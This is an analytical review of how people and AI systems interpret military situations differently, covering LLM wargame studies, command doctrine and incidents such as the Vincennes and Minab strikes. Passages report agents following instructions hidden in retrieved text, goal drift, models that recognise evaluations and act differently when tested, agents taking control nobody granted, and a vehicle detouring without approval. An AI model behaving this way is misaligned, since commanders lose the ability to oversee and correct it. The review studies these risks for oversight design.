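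People also fit events into a story about who the other side is and what it wants. In Wolfe's Arctic game, fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played against a Russia run by ChatGPT. When Norway tried to board the drilling platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video. The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability, but the experts thought it was too measured. They said Russian leaders try hard to avoid humiliation and often see hostility in well-meant Western actions, so a boarding attempt might provoke a sudden, disproportionate response. The model never made a nuclear threat. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, and no one could identify a Russian aim that this served.

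This difference came partly from the design of the prompt, which Wolfe notes penalised escalation and did not describe how President Putin behaves in a crisis. The experts' interpretation could also be wrong, because a staff that expects a furious response may see one in a routine naval movement.

### What the display leaves out

Software can also weigh the evidence sensibly but report too little of the result. Suppose the warship's display shows "hostile" above 50 per cent and "not hostile" below it. The operator sees "not hostile" whether the software's figure is 11 per cent or 49. If the display showed both the 11 per cent and the 2 per cent prior, the operator could work back to the factor of six, combine it with the morning's warning and reach 72 per cent.

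A ranked list also loses information because it shows the order of threats but not how much more serious one is than the next. The first two threats may be almost tied, or the first may be ten times as serious as the second. Many rankings also combine the probability of an attack with the harm it would do. A 5 per cent chance of a cruise missile might then rank above a 60 per cent chance of a small drone, and an operator who takes "first" to mean "most likely hostile" would misread the list.

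Showing a confidence score helps only if the score is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the aircraft scored at 70 per cent turn out to be hostile. Stadelmann and colleagues write that learned models can be confidently wrong, and that the methods for managing this take expertise and are often missing from commercial systems. A system can also lose its calibration when the share of hostile aircraft changes, even if the software stays the same. A score that was accurate when one unidentified aircraft in fifty was hostile will be far too low once three in ten are.

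People and models also tend to be uncertain about different cases. Muttenthaler and colleagues recorded how long people took to make each odd-one-out choice, as a rough measure of their uncertainty. On the broad comparisons, the unmodified models' uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with these times (correlations of about 0 to 0.18). An analyst who hesitates over an image may therefore get a quick, confident label from a model.

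### Three causes specific to agents

Agentic systems can diverge from people in ways that simpler software can't. Richard and colleagues illustrate three of these ways with scenarios, not experiments.

The agent that maintains the warships' common operational picture chooses its own sources and decides what counts as a gap in that picture. If it wrongly treats the northern sector as well covered, it sends no queries there, and the picture looks complete. An officer who would otherwise have sent a helicopter north never gets the evidence that would have changed both the officer's reading and the agent's. An agent may also obey instructions hidden in the text it retrieves, whereas an officer would find them strange in a report. Richard and colleagues cite research in which language models followed such instructions.

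When the watch changes, the same system passes on its inferences along with the original observations, without marking which is which. Richard and colleagues worry that the relieving officer can't tell how reliable the picture is. A more specific danger is that the officer will count the same evidence twice. Suppose the system inferred during the night that an aircraft was probably hostile, based only on its descent and radio silence. The new officer sees the radar track and the inference, and takes them for two independent signs. By Bayes' rule, a prior of 30 per cent then rises to 94 per cent instead of 72, which crosses even the cautious officer's threshold of 90.

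Two staffs might give a planning system the same problem and get different plans without either making a mistake. Small variations build up over the system's many steps and can change both the options and the completion times. Two staffs planning without the system would probably disagree too, but commanders expect that from people and know to ask about it. They may assume that the same software gives everyone the same answer, and so conclude from the different plans that the situations are different.

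### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Wargames allow a direct comparison, because people and models can receive the same briefing and choose from the same actions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early example. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models each simulated teams playing the same game. Over two moves, each team could choose from 21 actions.

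GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models matched on fewer. A match means that the researchers found no significant difference in how often the experts and the model chose an action across many games. A given team and a given model could still have disagreed.

The models' discussions differed more clearly from the experts'. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did, although one would expect such traits to affect a team of real people.

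*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human players were students in US graduate programmes, not experts, and had played four simulations, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, which the wildfire simulation didn't have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is roughly no better than chance, since picking at random among the three to six options for each choice would have matched the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

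Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops, but there may be a simpler explanation. The students learned and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the prompt printed in the paper asks each model for both rounds in a single reply. If the models never saw those results, some of the difference between their second-round choices and the students' comes from different inputs, not different readings of the same inputs. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this problem because a team's first move didn't change the briefing for its second. In Solopova's study, the first-round figures are better evidence than the second-round ones, and they still show the closest model differing from the students on nearly half of the choices.

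Payne's nuclear games had no human players, so they can't directly measure how models and people differ, but they have shaped the debate about what models are like. At least one side made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games. Panda and Reddie think the training text is the likely cause. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials admit their doubts rarely reach the internet.

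This explanation, which Panda and Reddie offer cautiously, is reasonable but incomplete. Solopova and colleagues found that the justifications their models produced mostly cited stability and cooperation, and Wolfe's experts complained that ChatGPT was too calm in the role of Russia. All of these models were presumably trained on much the same books, but the games differed in their prompts and available actions, and Payne's scenarios were nuclear crises from the start. The setting probably matters at least as much as the training, so a model's output could match a staff's judgment in one exercise and easily differ from it in the next.

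## Where interpretation sits in models of command

Models of command describe how a force gets from information to action. Most were developed with human commanders in mind, so they tend to place interpretation inside one person's head. When software classifies objects and ranks threats, some of the interpretation happens in the software, where the models don't show it.

### Boyd's loop and a loop for machines

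The best-known model is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it from studies of air combat in Korea and Vietnam and of older military history. Boyd wanted to explain how one side can disrupt the other's decision-making.

In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Blaha describes the stages of the OODA loop as Boyd drew them in 1996. In the observe stage, a person takes in information from the senses, other people and computer systems. In the orient stage, the person fits this information into an understanding of the situation. The person then decides on a course of action or goes back for more information, and acting tests the choice against the world. The results of an action feed only into the observe stage, so they can't affect the next decision until the person has interpreted them.

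Interpretation happens in the orient stage, which Boyd considered the most important. Heritage, culture, previous experience, new information and the person's analysis all shape it. Orientation also influences what the person looks for next, and it can guide action without a deliberate decision. For example, a pilot who takes an approaching aircraft for an attacker may turn away before consciously choosing to.

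Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) has no place for an interpretation that arrives from outside. When a display labels an aircraft "hostile", the software has already done some of the orienting, but the label counts as an observation in the loop. A headquarters that organises its work around the loop could easily leave nobody responsible for questioning the label.

Blaha proposes giving the machine its own loop and treating a human-machine team as two interacting loops. In its orient stage, the machine could combine its analysis of the data with a model of its operator to predict what the operator will understand or do next, which people find hard to do. That might help it warn an operator who is about to miss something, but it might also lead it to present whatever the operator already expects.

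Having two orient stages is an improvement because the model can then represent two different readings of the same input. But Blaha offers the idea as a language for thinking about teams and doesn't claim to show how to build one. Connecting the two loops on a diagram shows that the person and the machine exchange information, but not whether they end up agreeing.

Other writers have changed the loop because they found it too simple for command. Blaha describes one alternative, by Bryant, in which people hold an explicit conceptual model and compare incoming information with it. A second person, or a program, could then inspect the interpretation. Bryant's model dates from 2006, though, and Blaha groups it with others that describe human decisions.

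### NATO's cycle and the wider organisation

NATO developed its command and control (C2) cycle partly because people understood Boyd's loop in so many ways. Richard and colleagues describe the cycle as collecting, decision-making and effecting, linked by a connecting function. The cycle makes it easier to say where an agent would work. An agent that maintains the common operational picture would work mainly in collecting, and one that drafts plans would work in decision-making.

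None of these functions is called interpretation, which presumably falls at the end of collecting or the start of decision-making. The placement matters because a headquarters that automates "collecting" may believe it has handed over only the gathering of information, when the software also interprets it. Richard and colleagues point out that the NATO cycle and Boyd's loop are also limited because they follow a single decision-maker through a sequence and leave out who may authorise what, how echelons deal with each other and how information flows between them.

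David Alberts and Richard Hayes addressed those gaps in 2006. Their model uses three dimensions, rather than stages, to describe any approach to command: who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. In this model, anyone with information can interpret it, and the interpreter need not be human. The allocation of decision rights determines whose interpretation counts.

Richard and colleagues argue that an agentic system shifts all three dimensions at once, often without anyone explicitly deciding it should, and they use scenarios to show how this could happen.

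Decision rights can shift because of what a system's tools allow it to do. In one scenario, an agent recommends how to distribute units across a theatre. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and it also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might treat them as the same kind of action. A commander would see the second as theirs alone to decide, but nobody told the system this, and its tools let it propose either move.

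Communication changes when agents do the work of a staff. Suppose a planning system gives supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each returns a sensible plan, but the plans assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Human planners would probably have found the conflict by talking to each other, but now a coordinating agent combines the plans and those conversations no longer take place. In a coalition, connecting one more country's system can also change who exchanges information with whom, without any national authority having approved the change.

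Memory affects who knows what, because an officer coming on watch inherits the system's earlier inferences along with its observations.

The three dimensions can show where a divergence might arise, but not whether one has arisen. Richard and colleagues' criteria for effective command come closer to showing this. They include understanding (interpreting the operational implications correctly) and shared awareness (consistency across watches, echelons and partners). However, none of the criteria explicitly compares the person's interpretation with the machine's.

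### Mission command and the reading of intent

Mission command relies on interpretation more than the other models do, because subordinates have to work out for themselves what their commander would want. Its main American statement is the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which the US Army War College treats as current doctrine in its work on AI. The approach descends from reforms the Prussian army made after Napoleon defeated it. The reformers had realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

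The doctrine has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In a mission order, the commander specifies the result to achieve and leaves the method to the subordinate. Disciplined initiative means acting without further orders but within the commander's intent. A subordinate must therefore interpret both the situation and the intent, and can get either wrong.

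The U.S. Army says that a commander's statement of intent is probably too long if it is longer than a brief paragraph, and that soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. Commanders deliver it in person when they can, so that subordinates can ask questions. A paragraph is enough only because the people hearing it have similar training and use the same professional language.

The Army illustrates this with two letters from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the plan to him. Sherman replied six days later with a plan, and added that Johnston must be kept too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant doesn't ask for this in the passage the Army quotes. Sherman apparently inferred it from Grant's wish to have all parts of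 the army work together.

The doctrine allows for each echelon to understand the situation slightly differently, and holds that agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on the method. It also warns that shared understanding takes time to build and doesn't last, so commanders can't assume they have it. They have reason to control subordinates more tightly when there is less shared understanding, or when the legal and ethical questions are less clear. That advice could apply to software with little change.

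A machine subordinate would need much more than the paragraph stating the commander's intent. Its training data can include doctrine manuals, but Sherman could also draw on two years of fighting alongside Grant. The machine would have to notice when an order had stopped making sense, and know which gaps to fill and which to ask about. It would have to pursue the same purpose for days as its records grew. Its commander would also need a more reliable way to check its understanding of the intent than having it restate its orders, as human subordinates do.

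Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, are optimistic that mission command can extend to machines. They start from Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether six principles of mission command apply to machines. Bunker answered yes for risk acceptance, no for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change the four mixed answers to yes, though they describe a machine's understanding as functional and its initiative as bounded. They agree that a machine can't trust its commander, but think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough.

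Hepworth and colleagues report in their review that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, usually by asking people how well they understand the machine. They say nobody has measured, formalised or even defined the machine's understanding of the mission. Without a measure, it is hard to know whether a system has understood the intent or has only behaved well so far.

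People can misread machines too. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant. A quirk in its reward function makes it favor familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow, but the soldiers think it has bonded with the sergeant.

Explanations might help, though they can be as unreliable as restated orders. Air University's *Mission Command* summarizes the work of Catt, a researcher who recommends that subordinates be able to ask an AI system why it reached a conclusion, so that they can check it against the senior commander's intent before any lethal action.

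### Initiative or insubordination

In a scenario that Richard and colleagues title "Initiative or insubordination", an agent coordinates several echelons and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It can do this because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two changes look the same from outside.

Suppose the commander's intent is to get a division across a river by dawn without enemy interference. During the night, the system moves reconnaissance drones from the crossing to a rail yard. A new report may have placed rocket launchers in the yard, within range of the bridges. Or the system may have taken "without enemy interference" to mean "destroy as many enemy vehicles as possible", and the yard is full of vehicles. The commander sees the same order in both cases.

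By Bayes' rule, if the order is equally likely under both explanations, it is not evidence for either. A commander who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a misreading before seeing the order should still think so afterwards. Learning that a report about launchers had just arrived would help but would not be conclusive, because a system searching for vehicles would react to that report too.

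The change also spreads to other units. A brigade redirects its artillery to support the drones, and a battalion then moves ammunition for the artillery. Both are obeying a legitimate instruction. By the time someone asks why the drones moved, many other orders may depend on that move, and reversing it could be more dangerous than leaving it in place.

The commander can't solve this by forbidding changes, because mission command requires subordinates to make them. The Prussian tradition expected leaders to adapt to what they saw, even when this violated earlier directives. A change counts as initiative rather than insubordination if the subordinate has understood the purpose, and the commander can't tell that from the order to move the drones.

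Richard and colleagues class reordering priorities as control and setting the purpose as command. The system has taken over a part of control that no one decided to give it. If it has misread the purpose, it has in practice also changed what the operation is for.

### Evidence on goal drift

An agent may depart over time from the goal in its instructions, a tendency called goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated stock market where an agent had one of two conflicting goals, making money or reducing emissions, and messages and news pushed it towards the other. All the agents tended to drift more under this pressure and in long tasks that required them to adapt. One cause seemed to be pattern-matching, which grew stronger as the record of the task grew longer.

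In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Their drift score runs from 0 to 1. When all the money is invested in the two kinds of stock, the score is the share in the wrong kind. Over 30 rounds of trading, the newer models stayed at or very near zero despite the pressure.

The results were worse when a newer model took over from a weaker one. The older GPT-4o-mini traded for 30 rounds and drifted from the original goal, then a newer model received the full record and continued for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, generally further from the goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

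This matters for any headquarters that replaces its software during an operation or passes work from one agent to another, because even a better system may inherit the old one's mistake along with its files. The result for Claude also shows why a commander can't rely on a system's correct statement of the mission. If a system's interpretation is whatever drives its behaviour, a model that states one goal but pursues another has misread its instructions.

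Menon and colleagues also tested a change of orders. After 15 rounds, they replaced the profit goal in the original instructions with the emissions goal, without notifying the agent. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. The test was harder than the real situation in one respect, because a commander would announce a change of intent. But under a real commander, the agent would also have to overcome a much longer record of work towards the old intent.

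Unclear instructions caused some of the drift. One version of the prompt didn't say that the agent's budget included the stocks it already held. Adding this brought GPT-5-mini's drift to about zero but made little difference to most other models. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had been unsure what the instructions meant or had interpreted them to suit preferences they already had. A commander who gives a subordinate a vague order faces the same uncertainty.

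These experiments were small, with ten runs per condition in the stock market setting, and developers have since released stronger models. An inherited record had a quite different effect in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown. The researchers could also calculate how far an agent had drifted, because every stock was either right or wrong for the goal. A headquarters can't make that calculation for a goal like "get the division across without enemy interference".

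### Off Target

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, distinguishes unreliable systems, which are bad at their task, from misaligned ones, which have learned the wrong task. Improvement makes an unreliable targeting system more accurate, but it may only make a misaligned one better at finding the wrong targets. A misaligned system's errors may also compound, since they are all in the same direction.

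Tests can fail to reveal misalignment. CNAS describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a simple game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right. It had learned to go right, which in training looked the same as going for the coin. The system at the river crossing could have learned the wrong goal in a similar way. If the largest group of vehicles was also the main threat in every exercise, a system that had learned to go after the largest group would have passed them all.

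CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely to appear in war than elsewhere, because friction, deception and rapid change produce situations unlike those in training. Military work also requires behaviour that developers usually train models to avoid. A model may have to withhold information from someone without clearance, or help deceive an enemy, while remaining honest with its own commander. Whether an action is right then depends on who authorised it, which is harder to learn than a general rule.

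Some models also detect when researchers are testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this more than 80 per cent of the time in some evaluations, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When its developer, Anthropic, suppressed the parts of the model associated with detecting tests, the model misbehaved more often. A system might therefore appear to respect the commander's intent in an exercise but act differently in an operation.

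The paper reviews research on commercial models, much of it based on contrived scenarios. CNAS acknowledges that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in real use, and that little research has been done on whether military settings make it worse. The paper's distinction is still useful for the drones at the rail yard. More training in tracking vehicles would help a system that had confused trains with rocket launchers, but it would make matters worse if the system had misunderstood the purpose of the operation.

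### Synthesized Command and Control

Some writers think people will soon have no time to check decisions like this one. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that once AI can do every cognitive task at least as well as a human, any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. The commander's intent would then be decisive, because people would have little other influence on the fighting, but nobody would be watching if the machines misread that intent.

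Two proposals from 2026 try to keep people in command by giving them more influence before action starts. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose Synthesized Command and Control, which combines human and machine work at five levels of autonomy, from systems that only make recommendations to systems that direct themselves. Its safeguards include transparent outputs, auditable decision logs, and compulsory human checkpoints when events cross set thresholds.

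*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article by the same writers published in Breaking Defense a month later, put the idea in more technical terms. It argues that a machine has already shaped the choice by the time it asks for approval, and proposes building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights that apply to every step.

The article describes an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A. Its slow components, such as intent and policy, rarely change, while its fast components are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W, strengthens some components and weakens others, as an equaliser does with bass and treble. Applying W to A gives the resulting behaviour, S. The notation is inconsistent, since the caption to the article's diagram uses S for supervisory constraints.

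At the river crossing, the weighting doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Moving the drones is a fast reaction in both cases, so a filter that weakens fast reactions would suppress the response to the rocket launchers along with the hunt for vehicles. Fixing the intent in the slow components might protect it from drift. But someone first has to turn a sentence about a river crossing into numbers, which also requires interpretation, and the filter will preserve any mistake they make, such as rewarding the destruction of vehicles.

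A constraint would work better, though someone has to think of it beforehand. For example, a rule that two drones must stay over the crossing until the division is across would limit the damage from a misreading. The checkpoints and logs in the earlier version would help most. A log could show whether the report about the launchers arrived before the drones moved, and a checkpoint could make the system wait for a person to look. The Breaking Defense article puts less weight on such interventions and more on continuous control through the software, and neither version includes a trial.

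### Meaningful Human Command

The phrase "meaningful human command" has two meanings. Devitt introduced it in *Meaningful human command* (2023), together with the advance control directive. Hepworth and colleagues (2026) took up the phrase but based their version on mission command, and they state that they use it differently from Devitt.

In Hepworth and colleagues' version, a commander gives a machine the purpose, the limits and a list of events it must report, and the machine chooses its method. Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that must carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal. If leaving the route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The vehicle then repeats the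 mission and its main constraints back to the commander.

On the way, dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, reports the reason to the commander and stays within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message to the commander does not get through. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

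Reporting rules like these would help at the river crossing. The system would have to announce that it had moved the drones and say why, so the commander could notice if the reason had nothing to do with the crossing. The threshold for reporting would be harder to set, because a delay of 5 per cent is easy to measure but there is no obvious number for how far a change of priorities departs from the intent.

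The evacuation story also contains the problem it is supposed to solve, because the order told the vehicle to notify the commander about a long detour but not whether to wait for an answer. The vehicle would have gone ahead to save the soldier whether it understood the purpose or read "notify" as permission to do whatever it liked after sending a message. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as evidence that the vehicle is competent at mission command, and they rely on the story when they upgrade Bunker's assessments. But they wrote the story, including its successful outcome, so it can only illustrate their view.

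Devitt modelled advance control directives on the medical documents in which people say how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. A directive would record what an autonomous system may do when people can't supervise it properly, for example because it acts too fast, acts so slowly that nobody can stay attentive, or is part of a large swarm. Commanders would write the directive without time pressure and with expert advice. Beforehand, they would work with the system in simulations, slowing down a cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol until a person could follow each decision.

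A directive for the river crossing might let the system move the drones only in response to a reported threat to the bridges. If it moved them for any other reason, the commander would know that it had exceeded its authority. The rehearsals may be even more valuable than the directive, because a commander who watched the system abandon a simulated crossing to chase harmless vehicles would discover the misreading before it could hurt anyone.

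Devitt presents this as a method and leaves others to work out the legal requirements and operational limits. Devitt also notes that it is an open question whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for such a contract to satisfy law and ethics. Directives work best for situations people have foreseen, but mission command developed because so much in war is unforeseen. If the enemy threatened the bridges in a way nobody had imagined, a system that followed its directive exactly might leave the drones where they were.

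## Incidents in which people and machines held different readings

Experiments can show that people and machines interpret the same inputs differently, but they cannot show what happens as a result when the weapons are real. Four incidents give some idea of this. Official inquiries examined the first two in detail, while the other two, a Soviet false alarm and a US strike in Iran, are known mainly from interviews and press reports.

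### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Airliners and military jets shared the airfield. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft on radar and received the identifying code that its transponder sent in reply to radio queries.

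Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's formal investigation, could check the crew's memories against the system's data tapes. Aegis had recorded a steady climb from take-off and a transponder code of a kind that airliners use. It couldn't recognise types of aircraft, so it didn't identify this one as an airliner. It gave the crew a position, course, speed, altitude and code, and they had to work out from these what the aircraft was.

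The crew mistook the aircraft for an F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, although the tapes contain no such code from the airliner. The operator's equipment may still have been set to the area around the airfield and picked up a military aircraft there. As the airliner came closer, crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker might.

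Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously fitted the data to their expectations. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and the ship was already in a gunfight. These expectations seem to have led people to misperceive the evidence itself.

The display made the mistake easier to make because the large screens showed where the aircraft was going but not its altitude, which appeared on a small separate readout. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive numbers. Later researchers proposed another cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft. If that happened, some of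 the crew had received the wrong aircraft's data rather than misread the airliner's.

The crew's reading prevailed. Captain William Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and all 290 people on board died. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the *Sides*, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a better display of altitude. But he thought the crew's errors had not been crucial to the captain's decision, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching during a battle and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, reading the altitude correctly might not have saved the airliner.

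### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot air defence battery detected it on radar and queried its transponder, but got no reply. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the transponder had probably failed.

The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The board found the criteria for this category too broad. They covered so many kinds of missile that a friendly jet coming down to land could meet them.

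The battery's crew accepted the classification. They had about a minute to decide, and their only evidence was the symbol and the missing reply. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had poor access to the wider air picture. The board also noted that the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

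The crew and the machine both classified the track as a missile, so strictly speaking their readings did not differ. The people in the cockpit and at the headquarters that tracked friendly flights knew the track was a friendly aircraft, but they had no way to tell the battery in time.

It happened again on 2 April, when a Patriot crew mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two losses, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, but no one was hurt.

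The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. Patriot had successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries, so the radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the software misclassified only one in a million of these observations as a missile, it would still have reported several false missiles during the campaign, perhaps nearly as many as the real ones. Even a crew that correctly believed the system rarely made mistakes should therefore have checked a given missile symbol before trusting it.

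The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had to approve the shot, so this change would help only if operators also got information independent of the system.

### A Soviet false alarm, 1983

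Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above an American missile field. The satellites were supposed to spot the flare of a rocket engine against the dark background of space, and the angle of the sun had briefly made the reflection look similar.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, responsible for passing warnings up the chain of command. The computers reported one missile launch, then four more, and rated the alarm at their highest level of reliability.

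Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. The satellite system was also new and not fully trusted, and ground radars had detected nothing. The software counted launches but could not assess whether they resembled an American first strike, so its reading of what the five flashes meant differed from Petrov's.

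Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, and his reading prevailed. No missiles arrived. He later received a reprimand for not keeping the log up to date.

Moscow has never published an inquiry. The story comes mostly from interviews Petrov gave from the 1990s onwards and from the memoirs of a retired general, Yuri Votintsev. Petrov described the judgment as roughly an even bet. If so, the decision depended less on the reading than on the consequences of each mistake. A false report of an attack might have started a nuclear war, while a false report of a malfunction would have deprived the leadership of some minutes of warning. Russian diplomats said in 2006 that no single system's alarm could have triggered a launch. It is therefore uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war, but there is no serious doubt that the machine was wrong and Petrov overruled it.

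### The school at Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and that three strikes hit the compound in quick succession.

Accounts of the death toll differ. In a letter, twenty-five US senators cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

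The US military had a target database record and a series of satellite images of a building that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) established from the images that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls were added. The database record still listed the building as military.

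The first account came in March from people who had heard the preliminary findings of the military's own investigation. They said officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against recent imagery, and investigators didn't yet know why nobody had. Investigators had also looked at whether AI was to blame, but officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology.

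Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, got a similar account from former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said that planners had selected the base long in advance, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it's unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search turned up the school. That is plausible for a system designed to search, but the software in use may not have been searching.

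The error also has a precedent from before AI. In 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the change as early as 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times version, the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the record, and in a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine's office complained that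 they kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

At least one analyst had read the site correctly seven years before the strike. The conflict with the database entry went undetected because nobody with authority over the strike knew of the analyst's reading. The later reviews may have made things worse, because a planner who saw that a target had passed several checks would reasonably have trusted the original entry more, even if each check had only repeated it.

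US doctrine includes an optional further step, target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same outdated classification would not have exposed the mistake.

In July, CNN's sources complicated the earlier accounts by saying that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as alerts inside the platform used to develop targets. According to CNN's report, as relayed by 袁 (2026) of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers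 for targets, so analysts first updated the ones they considered most dangerous, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one at Minab, had not been updated when the war began.

All of this comes from three anonymous sources, two of whom said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". The warnings didn't identify the school. According to 袁, both databases indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. A warning that applies to so many entries is little help in picking out the one that has become a school, but it is a good reason to check them all or leave some off the list. The machine's reading was, in effect, that the site was military but the information might be out of date, and commanders acted only on the military classification.

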